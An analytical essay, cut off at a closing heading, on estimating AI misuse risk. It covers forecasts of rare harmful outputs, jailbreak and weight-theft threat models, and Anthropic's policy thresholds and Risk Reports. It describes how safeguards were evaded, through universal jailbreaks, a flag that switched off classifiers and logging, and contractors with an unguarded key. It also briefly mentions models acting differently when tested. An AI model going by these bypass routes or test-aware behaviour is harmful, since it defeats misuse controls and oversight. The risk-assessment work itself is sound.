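A language model's answers vary by chance, so a request it refuses in a test might still get a harmful answer one time in 10,000. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, most of them at Anthropic) calls this chance the request's elicitation probability. The paper estimates it by sampling many answers to the same request, or by calculating how likely the model is to produce one specified harmful answer. A developer can then learn which requests came close to getting a harmful answer, even if none did in the test.

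They then look at how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of requests. They convert each probability *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*), and find that the highest scores lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of requests. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the sample and extend it. An invented example shows what such a line can imply:

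| Number of requests | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of requests halves the number of zeros in the odds that the most effective request works, for example from one in 10,000 to one in 100. A developer that tried 1,000 requests once each would probably see none of them work, yet among 100,000 requests there would probably be one that works about one time in ten.

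Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 requests for each substance, and used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. When they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, 72% were that close, and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, forecast too low 72% of the time.

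The average error was a factor of about 50. Since nearly three-quarters of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. A developer whose forecast was close to its limit would therefore need a very wide safety margin.

Most of these experiments counted only one exact harmful sentence as a failure. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key piece of information. They predicted whether any request would succeed more than half the time, and were right in 75% of cases.

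Their longest forecasts covered a thousandfold increase in the number of requests, whereas a popular model may receive billions of requests a day. They see no obstacle to extending the line that far but haven't tested it. They also assumed that requests after release would resemble those in the sample and that attackers would not adapt to the model.

Later work suggests that the resemblance matters a lot. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the method to real chatbot prompts marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. In an example chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

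A test sample can miss a rare but dangerous kind of request. If one prompt in 100 million is of that kind, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while a deployment with ten billion prompts will contain about a hundred. If scores on ordinary prompts reveal little about the rare ones, a better forecasting formula won't help. Schwarzer and Niekum instead trained models to fail more predictably, and reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings. It is unclear whether this would work against people who invent new kinds of request after release.

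*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts from a similar approach. But its 7,725 requests were 25 paraphrases of each of 309 originals. If the researchers split them at random between the sample and the simulated deployment, most requests had near-copies in both, which would have made forecasting much easier.

A developer can also search deliberately for the worst failures. This search may find a dangerous kind of request that a random sample would miss, but as *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes, the search doesn't show how often such failures would occur in ordinary use.

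### When the assumptions fail

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, though they think a developer can choose cautious versions of all of them. In the invented case with a $10 million limit, each of these changes would be enough to put the model over the limit:

| Change | Increase in yearly harm |
|---|---|
| None | $5 million |
| One attacker in ten has access without safeguards | $11 million |
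| Attackers get past safeguards twice as fast as testers | $18 million |
| The number of attempts doubles | $23 million |
| A universal jailbreak spreads to every attacker | $63 million |

The third row assumes that success rises to 3% for attackers who persist for three months and 22% for those who persist for a year. Attackers could find weaknesses faster than the testers, even if the testers are more skilled on average, because thousands of people may be looking and only dozens of them may be testers. One unusually good method, once shared, would help attackers who could never have found it themselves. Because methods can be shared, treating attackers' attempts as independent can badly understate the risk.

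Clymer and colleagues also keep the number of attempts fixed, so unlike Righetti, they leave out any increase in attempts that AI causes, unless the specialists add it by hand.

The test results could also be misleading if the model behaved differently when it recognised that it was being tested. Clymer and colleagues considered this unlikely, partly because the models of early 2025 seemed unable to keep up such a deception reliably. A developer would have to reassess this for each new model.

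Finally, the safeguards have to be switched on wherever people use the model. A gap in classifier coverage, such as one at Anthropic, can leave some users with weaker safeguards than those the red team faced, and someone who steals the weights can run the model with none. More red-teaming of the protected version would not reveal either problem. The developer would have to check separately that every route to the model passes through the safeguards it tested.

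## The risk that model weights are stolen

A developer that finds people misusing its model can ban them and strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic did both in 2026 after learning that people had used its Claude models in ways that could support work on biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Neither response works on a stolen copy, because the thief runs it on computers that the developer can't see or control. A stolen copy keeps its refusal training, but whoever holds the weights can remove it. The loss is also permanent, because nobody can recall a file that other people have copied.

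Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, but RAND (2024) estimated that running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that someone who has a weight file can use and adapt the model at once, without doing any research. Someone who steals a training method still needs computing power, data and engineers.

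### Five classes of attacker

The cost estimate comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, for which Sella Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 specialists from AI companies, government and the security industry. They sorted attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. They also listed 38 methods that could bring an attacker closer to the weights, from deceiving employees to armed break-ins, and scored each class's chance of success with each method. The last column counts the methods that received a score of at least 60%:

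| Class | Size of operation | Budget up to | Methods with at least a 60% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person, several days | $1,000 | 0 of 38 |
| OC2: opportunistic professionals | One skilled person, several weeks | $10,000 | 2 |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months | $1 million | 13 |
| OC4: standard operations by leading states | 100 people, one year | $10 million | 18 |
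| OC5: top-priority operations by leading states | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion | 29 |

Insiders are in OC3 because they already have access, although they usually have far less money and skill than a crime syndicate. RAND estimates that the most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful of OC5 operations.

Each of these scores is the chance that a single step succeeds, meaning that it brings the attacker closer to the weights. The scores are for attacks on an average technology company with basic security, by whichever member of the attacker class is best at that method. For example, crime syndicates and insiders have a 60–80% chance of success with bribery, but that is not their chance of stealing a leading developer's model.

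An assessor also can't calculate the chance of theft from the scores alone, because they don't cover how many steps each route requires, how many routes are open or how far the steps and routes depend on each other. For example, a theft that requires three independent steps, each with a 70% chance of success, has a 34% chance of succeeding. A second independent route with the same odds raises the chance of theft to 57%.

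The scores are also rough. Most specialists commented on only a minority of the methods, and Nevo and colleagues describe the results as a "center of mass" of opinion rather than a mathematical average. The specialists largely agreed about weaker attackers but disagreed much more about states, which are the most likely to succeed.

### Five security levels

RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the class of attackers with the same number. SL1 amounts to using reputable cloud services and standard precautions. SL2 requires a company to apply the industry's best practices everywhere, but doesn't cover insiders. SL3 adds protection against insiders, mainly by reducing the number of people who can reach the weights and limiting what they can do with them. It also requires two independent layers of security, so that one failure doesn't expose the weights.

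SL4 has four independent layers, and the most important protections must be built into hardware because a state may know of software flaws nobody else has found. SL5 has eight layers, and the company keeps the weights on a network with no outside connection, except for the copies that serve customers. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve and expected developers to need help from national security agencies.

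The first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which covers the highest security level, came out in May 2026. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a data centre for running models, which engineers could build with proven technology. But it would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A company that serves the public and updates its models often would find those limits hard to accept.

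RAND doesn't give a probability of theft for each security level. A system at SL4 "can likely thwart most standard operations" by leading states, but a developer may face many such operations. If its defences stop 95% of them and it faces ten in a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40%, assuming they are independent. Some of RAND's specialists thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

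### What Anthropic's security is meant to stop

Anthropic gives its more capable models a stronger set of safeguards called ASL-3, which includes protection for the weights. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, the company said that this protection was designed to stop most attackers outside governments, including criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It excluded three kinds of attacker:

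- state programmes that specifically target Anthropic
- about ten non-state groups with the resources or backing of a state
- sophisticated insiders

Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as anyone, regardless of skill, who has lasting access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. It said that defending against such insiders and against states would take "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

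On RAND's scale, this puts Anthropic's stated aim somewhere between SL2 and SL3. Anthropic aims to stop most of the outsiders in OC3, but a system at SL3 should also stop insiders with significant access, such as a senior researcher. This comparison relies on the company's description of its own security, and an outside assessor might place it higher or lower.

Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its sensitive systems. Frontier models take up terabytes, so a slow connection gives the company time to notice a theft. Copying out a hypothetical two-terabyte model would take under six hours at 100 megabytes per second, but 23 days at one megabyte per second. RAND's specialists argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful, while others thought they would achieve little and get in the way of legitimate work. Anthropic also requires a second employee to approve access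 to the weights, which makes it harder for one dishonest or compromised employee to take them.

A developer with security like this can reasonably argue that ordinary criminals are unlikely to steal its model, but not that states are unlikely to. An estimate of misuse risk has to include theft by both.

### Adding theft to the estimate

Let *p* be the chance that someone steals the weights and spreads them widely enough for would-be attackers to use. Then

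*yearly risk = (1 − p) × risk with safeguards + p × risk without safeguards*

Righetti's model of lone-attacker epidemics supplies a baseline of 0.15% a year and a risk of about 1.0% with unguarded AI, rounded here to 1.05% so that the increase is 0.9 percentage points. Suppose that safeguards remove 90% of this increase, which leaves a yearly risk of 0.24%. The table also includes safeguards that remove 99%. Both percentages and all the chances of theft are invented:

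| Chance of theft and wide release | Yearly risk if safeguards remove 90% | Yearly risk if safeguards remove 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.24% | 0.16% |
| 5% | 0.28% | 0.20% |
| 20% | 0.40% | 0.34% |

With the weaker safeguards, a 20% chance of theft nearly triples the risk that the model adds to the baseline, from 0.09 to 0.25 percentage points. Better safeguards then help little, because they don't apply to a stolen copy. Cutting their failures by a factor of ten lowers the yearly risk from 0.40% to 0.34%, and even perfect safeguards would leave it at 0.33%. Halving the chance of theft lowers it to 0.32%.

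A limit on added risk can therefore imply a limit on the chance of theft. If the developer has promised to add no more than 0.1 percentage points a year, the model meets the limit when *p* is zero but exceeds it when *p* is 5%. The developer would have to keep *p* below about 1.2%, and nobody can estimate the chance of theft that precisely. Righetti's figures are also medians, whereas a weighted average like this one strictly requires means, so the results only illustrate how to combine the estimates.

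The formula covers one year, but weights that have been stolen and widely released stay in circulation. If the chance of theft and wide release is 5% each year, the chance that the weights are in circulation by the end of the third year is 14%. The yearly risk would then be about 0.36%, even though neither the safeguards nor the security had weakened.

Theft can also happen before a model is released. RAND's security levels cover the computers used for training, research and internal work as well as those that serve customers. Suppose the chance that the weights are stolen and widely released is 4% if the developer keeps the model to itself and 5% if it sells access. The yearly risk is then about 0.19% in the first case and 0.28% in the second. Most of the risk from theft exists either way, so it is a weak reason to withhold a finished model and a much better reason to improve security before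 training one.

### Thieves who keep the model to themselves

The lone attackers in Righetti's model have few resources, and most could not steal weights from a well-defended company. They would benefit from someone else's theft only if the thief sold, published or lost the model. States are the thieves most likely to succeed, but they may have good reasons not to share a stolen model. Publishing it would give up their advantage, alert the developer and arm their enemies.

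An assessor can allow for this by estimating theft and wide release separately for each kind of thief. With invented figures:

| Thief | Chance of theft per year | Chance of wide release after theft | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals and insiders | 2% | 50% | 1% |
| States | 15% | 10% | 1.5% |

The chance of theft is about 17%, but the chance of theft followed by wide release is about 2.5%. Putting 17% into the formula would give a yearly risk of 0.38%, while 2.5% gives 0.26%. In this example, criminals and insiders contribute almost as much as states, although they are far less likely to steal the model. The lower security levels are therefore more valuable than the chance of theft alone would suggest.

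A state that steals a model could do harm without publishing it, by using it for its own cyberattacks or weapons programmes. Righetti's estimate leaves out states, so an assessor who uses the smaller *p* for lone attackers needs a separate risk model for the state itself. The state's copy could also leak later, through a second theft or a dishonest official, so the chance of wide release should include leaks as well as deliberate publication.

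### When open models catch up

A stolen model adds less risk once equally capable open-weight models are available. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that open models were about four months behind the leading closed ones. If that lag holds for the relevant abilities, a model stolen on its release day gives attackers something new for only a third of the first year. A 20% chance of theft and wide release would then add about 0.05 percentage points to that year's risk, instead of 0.16.

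This lowers only the marginal risk of theft. If an equally capable open model were available without effective safeguards from the fifth month onwards, attackers would not need the stolen one. The total risk would be at a yearly rate of 1.05% for the remaining eight months and would average about 0.83% over the whole year. The developer could truthfully report that theft of its model added very little risk, even though the total risk had more than tripled that year.

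Open models' lag on general benchmarks may not apply to a particular kind of misuse. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the open-weight model Kimi K3, acknowledges that it trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to CBS News, the company also says that Kimi K3 outperforms Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. Open models could likewise be ahead in one dangerous skill and more than a year behind in another, so a developer that relies on the lag in a misuse estimate would need to measure it on the skills in its risk model. The lag is also counted from a model's public release, so thieves who stole it months earlier would have a longer lead.

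Rivals can shorten the lag by distillation, which is training one model on another's answers. In September 2026, three US security agencies warned that six companies based in China had done this on a large scale with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026). Distillation copies some of a model's abilities from its ordinary answers, so securing the weight file does not prevent it. RAND included distillation among its 38 methods and gave it a 40–60% chance of success in an OC5 operation, though its specialists were very unsure about attacks specific to AI.

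If a company distils a closed model and publishes the result, attackers can get the copied abilities from an open model. An assessor has to count this risk only once, because including it both as theft and as progress in open models would exaggerate it.

### A record with few confirmed thefts

Public cases are of little help in estimating *p*. RAND counted one or arguably two leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing reports about Meta in March 2023 and Mistral in January 2024. No developer appears to have confirmed the theft of a leading closed model's weights in 2025 or 2026.

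A few years without a confirmed theft is weak evidence of safety. If five developers have each gone three years without one, the rule of three (3/*n*, where *n* is 15 developer-years) gives a 95% upper bound of 20% a year for each developer, assuming that all five face the same risk and every theft comes to light. If only one theft in four comes to light, the bound rises to 80%, and the record is then compatible with almost any value an assessor might choose.

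Many thefts would probably stay hidden. Copying a file leaves the original in place, and RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced attackers last for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security specialists RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Governments may therefore be able to estimate the risk of theft better than developers can.

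An assessor could estimate the risk of theft from past break-ins at other organisations. US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft have all suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. These cases show that capable attackers sometimes get through strong defences, but they can't give a success rate because they leave out failed attempts. Estimates based on the cost of an attack can also mislead. RAND points out that a state often already owns the necessary tools, and reusing them costs it far less than building them would cost a newcomer.

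A closer look at the developer's own defences would help more, but developers keep many of the details secret. Anthropic removed part of its description of two-person approval from the published report, citing public safety. Publishing everything could help a thief, but outsiders can't judge whether the defences work without the details. Testers with confidential access could try to copy the weights and report how far they got, which would remove some of the guesswork about criminals and insiders. They would learn less about states, because they may not know the best methods states use.

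## Anthropic's uplift threshold and Risk Reports

When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it ran a trial in which people had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use the internet but no Anthropic models, while the other group had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic's threshold was an uplift of 2.8, meaning an average score 2.8 times the control group's. Anthropic listed the results again in its February 2026 Risk Report. The last column below, and the threshold score of 70%, follow from the control group's 25%:

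| | Score | Uplift | Uplift at the ends of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 25% | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 | 1.2 to 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 | 2.0 to 3.0 |
| Threshold | 70% | 2.8 | |

Opus 4 scored seven points below the threshold, about half its 13-point margin of error. The chance that its true score was above 70% is roughly 30% if that margin is one standard error, and about 15% if it marks a 95% interval. Neither estimate includes the uncertainty in the control group's score. Sonnet 4's whole range was below the threshold.

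A control score of 25% also caps the uplift at four, because nobody can score more than 100%. If the control score had been 40%, the cap would have been 2.5, and no model could have reached the threshold however much it helped. Participants using a model would have reached it by scoring 14% if the control score had been 5%. The score needed to reach the threshold therefore depends on the control group, and people with only the internet may do better in later trials as free AI tools improve.

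A plan's score also doesn't measure its chance of success. Every participant's plan contained critical failures, so a plan that scored 63% might have been as certain to fail as one that scored 25%. To derive a threshold from a limit on risk, as Koessler and colleagues recommend, Anthropic would have to estimate how plan scores relate to attackers' chance of success, and how that chance relates to expected harm. The February report doesn't derive the 2.8 threshold this way. Outsiders can see that Opus 4 scored below the threshold, but they can't tell how much harm Anthropic associated with a model above it.

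### Why a near miss was enough

Anthropic gave Opus 4 the stronger ASL-3 safeguards anyway, including blocking classifiers, because of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary framework it has used for catastrophic risks since 2023. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), an October 2024 update had replaced tests fixed in advance with "an affirmative case that models are sufficiently far from Capability Thresholds". The company had to show that a model was safely below the threshold, and it could not do so with a result whose margin of error crossed the threshold.

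Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience, who questioned Opus 4 for three days, also found that the model substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, although it still made critical errors. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 safeguards, but could rule this out for Sonnet 4.

Using a threshold this way means accepting some false alarms. If Opus 4 was below 2.8, the classifiers inconvenienced legitimate biologists for little gain. But a 15–30% chance that it was above 2.8 is high when leaving out the classifiers could contribute to an epidemic. The weakness is that the policy doesn't define how close to a threshold a model can score before it needs stronger safeguards. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.76 on a long virology task with a threshold of 0.8, the highest score of any model under Anthropic's weaker ASL-2 safeguards. The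 corresponding score on a second task was only 0.635, which gave Anthropic some reason to keep the model under ASL-2, but it had to make that decision by judgement because the policy had no rule for it.

Since Opus 4, Anthropic has required ASL-3 safeguards for every model with similar or greater general capabilities. It has reserved the expensive uplift trials for weaker models that might not need those safeguards, and never ran one on Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model in February 2026. Anthropic can now use the 2.8 threshold to exempt a weaker model from stronger safeguards, but doesn't use it to measure how dangerous its best models have become.

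### Version 3 of the policy

Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own.

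Anthropic argues that total risk depends on what every developer does. It says that if a careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. But every developer can reason this way while the small increases in risk add up.

Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that it is ahead and that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will wait until its own protections match theirs. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. Williams and colleagues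 feared the same problem with policies that depend on rivals.

Both promises cover only "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by their ability to automate AI research, without reference to weapons. A model could therefore cross both of the policy's weapons thresholds without triggering a promise to delay. The company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

The two weapons thresholds are known as CB-1 and CB-2, for "chemical and biological":

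| | CB-1: known weapons | CB-2: novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training, such as a STEM degree, to obtain and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe | The model can stand in for the scarce experts without whom a well-funded team could not develop a new weapon |
| What Anthropic will do | Keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 | Extend safeguards of that strength to more uses of its models |
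| What it recommends for all developers | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe | The same argument for well-resourced teams, which would probably require security at about RAND's SL4 |

Anthropic's plan for CB-1 should also satisfy its recommendation for the industry, and the company expects to keep meeting both. For CB-2, there is a gap between the plan and the recommendation, because ASL-3 security is not meant to stop the state attackers that SL4 is meant to protect against.

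Neither threshold contains a number. CB-1 resembles the threshold in Righetti's model, which also concerns STEM graduates, but CB-1 uses the word "significantly" where Righetti specifies a gain of 10 percentage points. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. This lets it use better tests as they appear, but two evaluators with the same results could reach different conclusions.

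Wording like this is also easy to revise. In version 3.0, a model met CB-2 if it could "significantly help" threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Since version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May 2026, the model must "functionally substitute" for world-leading specialists (there might be a few hundred). The revision also lowered the required severity from damage far beyond that of COVID-19 to damage comparable with it or worse.

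The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that by August Anthropic thought its models might give significant uplift to the relevant threat actors, but did not meet the new threshold. They might well have met the old one. Anthropic said it revised the threshold to track the threat more closely, and a model that only speeds up an expert team plausibly adds much less risk than one that replaces a missing expert. But revising a threshold as models approach it loses much of the advantage of fixing it in advance, even if the new wording is better.

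### How Anthropic reached "very low but not negligible"

Version 3 of the policy also requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers the company's activities as a whole, including safeguards, security and models used only internally, and Anthropic must explain in it why the benefits justify the risk. In the first report, published in February 2026, Anthropic rated its contribution to catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible".

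Anthropic first considers severity, citing estimates of the output lost to COVID-19 that range from $8.5 trillion over two years to $28 trillion over six. On likelihood, it notes that terrorists have rarely used such weapons and have caused limited casualties. A footnote cites Righetti's model to support the statement that AI could "materially increase the likelihood" of an attack. Anthropic doesn't use his probabilities or offer its own, so the citation explains the company's concern about the threat but doesn't affect the rating.

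Anthropic thought that its ASL-3 models "potentially" met CB-1. It said it was uncertain because it didn't know how skilled real attackers would be, specialists disagreed about tacit knowledge, and it could test models only on harmless stand-ins for the dangerous tasks. It is therefore hard to infer from a model's test scores how much the model would help over months of real work.

Because the model's capability is in doubt, the rating depends mostly on the safeguards. Anthropic assumes that an attack would take months and that a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks, so an attacker would need a universal jailbreak that works repeatedly without making the model's answers worse. In 2025 Anthropic predicted that effective, publicly known jailbreaks of this kind would exist on at most 10–20% of days. As of February 2026, it knew of no public ones since it introduced the classifiers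 in May 2025, even though more than a hundred hackers a month were looking and it offered them up to $45,000 for each new universal jailbreak. But these hackers and other testers found some privately, and Anthropic took longer to fix them than it had hoped.

Anthropic then considered seven other routes, one of which it redacted. They include buying a secret jailbreak, abusing a vetted customer's access and stealing the weights. It judged the six it described less likely than a public jailbreak, and some plainly unlikely. It did not combine their likelihoods. If seven independent routes each had a 2% chance of being open to an attacker, for example, the chance that at least one was open would be about 13%.

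The assumption that attacks require prolonged help is also weak, as Anthropic acknowledges. Someone might get a detailed plan in a single session and carry it out alone. Anthropic doubts this but is "not in a position to have a confident view". If it's wrong, a jailbreak that works for only an afternoon is much more dangerous than its argument implies, and it has less evidence about such short-lived jailbreaks.

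Anthropic applied its rating to both marginal and absolute risk. It defines absolute risk as the risk the whole industry would create if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. This is a useful test of whether its standards would be good enough for everyone, but it leaves out the added risk from competitors with weaker safeguards. A reader who takes "absolute" to mean the total risk people face could find the rating more reassuring than it should be.

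Under the policy, if the absolute risk is high and Anthropic justifies a release by arguing that it adds little to that risk, it must compare itself with competitors, set out the benefits and describe what it has done to warn the public. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report. None of these requirements applied in February, because Anthropic's initial ratings put every risk at low or very low.

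Anthropic rated the risk for novel weapons as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" and did use a numerical threshold. In a trial, people with doctorates used Opus 4.6 to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Anthropic would count an average of 1.8 or more critical failures as evidence against dangerous capability, and the protocols averaged 5.6. Other tests were less reassuring. The model passed the upper threshold on three of six short computational biology tasks, and scored 0.60 on creative biology questions, compared with 0.14 for people with doctorates.

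Anthropic had not extended its classifiers to all the uses that novel weapons might involve, because blocking those uses could slow valuable research. It wasn't sure that any way of reducing the risk from such weapons to "very low" would pass a cost-benefit test, which it was using here instead of a fixed limit on the risk.

### Eleven months without classifiers

While Anthropic was writing that report, its classifiers were not running on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. The gap lasted from May 2025, when the company first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed it in its second Risk Report on 14 August. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. A software flag meant only for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging,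 so nobody could have noticed the gap by reviewing the logs.

Outside vendors had vetted the contractors. Anthropic found that many of these vendors had no screening "capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors", and that before April 2026 such an actor could probably have been hired by one of them, for instance as a red-teamer. Most contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

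In its February report, Anthropic counted the people who could legitimately use its models without classifiers: up to 10,000 at a life sciences company, a few hundred others, and government users with security clearances. The report did not mention the 50,000 contractors, who were about five times as numerous as the largest commercial group. It did list the abuse of vetted access, which resembled the contractors' route, but Anthropic had not vetted the contractors and didn't know they had access. Anthropic also expected that its classifiers would rarely be down, and said that an outage would be somewhat worse than a universal jailbreak. The contractors had already had access without classifiers for nine months.

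To find such gaps, Anthropic regularly sent the same test prompts to its models on its own service and on Amazon's and Google's clouds, and verified that the classifiers blocked the same content everywhere. But it ran this check only on the routes it had thought of. In August the company wrote that in February it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". If a company leaves something out of its risk model, it can therefore also leave it out of the tests meant to confirm that model.

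Such a gap can greatly change a numerical estimate. Suppose classifiers prevent 99% of the harm that a model would otherwise add. If one would-be attacker in a hundred can reach the model without them, the remaining harm roughly doubles. Better classifiers would hardly reduce the harm from those attackers, just as with stolen weights. The jailbreak hunters could not have found the problem, because Anthropic paid them to defeat the classifiers, not to look for places where it had forgotten to switch them on.

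Afterwards, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to search everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations with possible harmful uses but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

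The search is good evidence that nothing terrible happened on a large scale. It is weaker evidence about the red-teamers, whose job would have given an attacker the best cover. Staff read 30 of the red-teamers' roughly 378 flagged transcripts. They found no misuse, which by the rule of three puts an upper bound of about 10% on the misuse rate in the rest, or more than 30 transcripts. The conclusion also depends on how often Sonnet 5 missed harmful conversations, and on the same assumption that short conversations give little help.

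The absence of harm doesn't make the earlier estimate right. Lewis and colleagues likewise counted the failed shutdown test at the German reactor, although it was only a test. Anthropic now rates the February risk from known weapons as "low" instead of "very low". It also thinks the discovery makes it more likely that it has missed similar problems. A developer could allow for such problems by adding a term to its risk model for unguarded access through unknown routes, and basing the term's size on how often it has found such routes in the past.

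Another example came in April 2026, when an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and were using models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Claude Mythos Preview, then one of the company's most capable models, without the biological classifiers. Anthropic closed the route within hours of learning about it, but again had not found the problem through its own monitoring.

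These failures came as the safeguards were becoming more important. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview, says that the model had "likely crossed" CB-1 and could save even experts substantial time. In February, the company had said only that it could not rule this out for Opus 4.6. Yet it still rated the risk from Mythos Preview "very low but not negligible". If a stronger model gets the same rating, either Anthropic has more confidence in the safeguards or the rating is too broad to reflect the change.

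### What "low" means

The two Risk Reports cover four kinds of risk. For August, the ratings come from The Next Web and two commentaries, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) and Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*:

| Risk | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible (since corrected to low) | Low but not negligible |
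| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |
| Misaligned models in high-stakes settings | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research and development | Very low | Low, with less confidence |

It's hard to tell even which ratings changed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that two rose, known weapons and misalignment, and that automated research stayed at "low", but Anthropic had published that rating as "very low" in February. Anthropic raised the misalignment rating after incidents in cybersecurity tests, but added that its arguments "likely still support" the lower one. Neither "low" nor "very low" is defined, so it's hard to say what evidence would decide between them. Mowshowitz makes the same complaint and would be inclined to call the misalignment risk "medium".

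Other fields tie such words to numbers. British intelligence analysts use the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) probability yardstick. It defines a "remote chance" as up to about 5%, "highly unlikely" as about 10–20%, and so on up to "almost certain" at 95% or more. People can then compare one analyst's words with another's and check later how often the "highly unlikely" events happened.

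The scale would be too coarse for catastrophes, though. Righetti's estimates of the yearly chance of an epidemic, 0.15% today and 1.0% with unguarded AI, would both count as a "remote chance". A company would need narrower bands at the bottom, perhaps divided by factors of ten, and would have to name the event and the period. "Very low" could then mean, for example, that the company's models add less than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people. Critics could dispute that claim, and the company would have to say how much of its limit the contractor gap had used up.

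Anthropic gave some numbers to support its rating for novel weapons in August. According to Mowshowitz, it gave each threat actor a 1–10% chance of attempting to develop such a weapon, each attempt a 1–10% chance of success, and a finished weapon a 5–20% chance per decade of being released, on purpose or by accident. For each actor, these multiply to between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500. Anthropic's totals ran from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. Mowshowitz asks how many threat actors Anthropic had in mind, and the totals fit if there were about ten.

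The top of that range is about 0.2% a year, and Mowshowitz thinks even this is too low. In February, Anthropic itself cited credible evidence that secret weapons programmes exist, which is hard to reconcile with a chance of at most 10% that a given actor would try. Mowshowitz also points out that dangerous pathogens have escaped by accident. The steps may also depend on one another, because a state that expects to succeed is more likely to start. Multiplying separate ranges would then underestimate the total.

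A reader who sees "low" may also think only of the probability and overlook a large expected harm. If an event as costly as COVID-19 had a 0.2% chance of happening each year, its expected cost would be $56 billion a year, using the $28 trillion estimate. Anthropic thinks a novel weapon could do at least ten times as much damage, which would raise the expected cost to at least $560 billion a year. These figures cover the event whatever its cause, and AI would account for only part of them.

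### Who checks the reports

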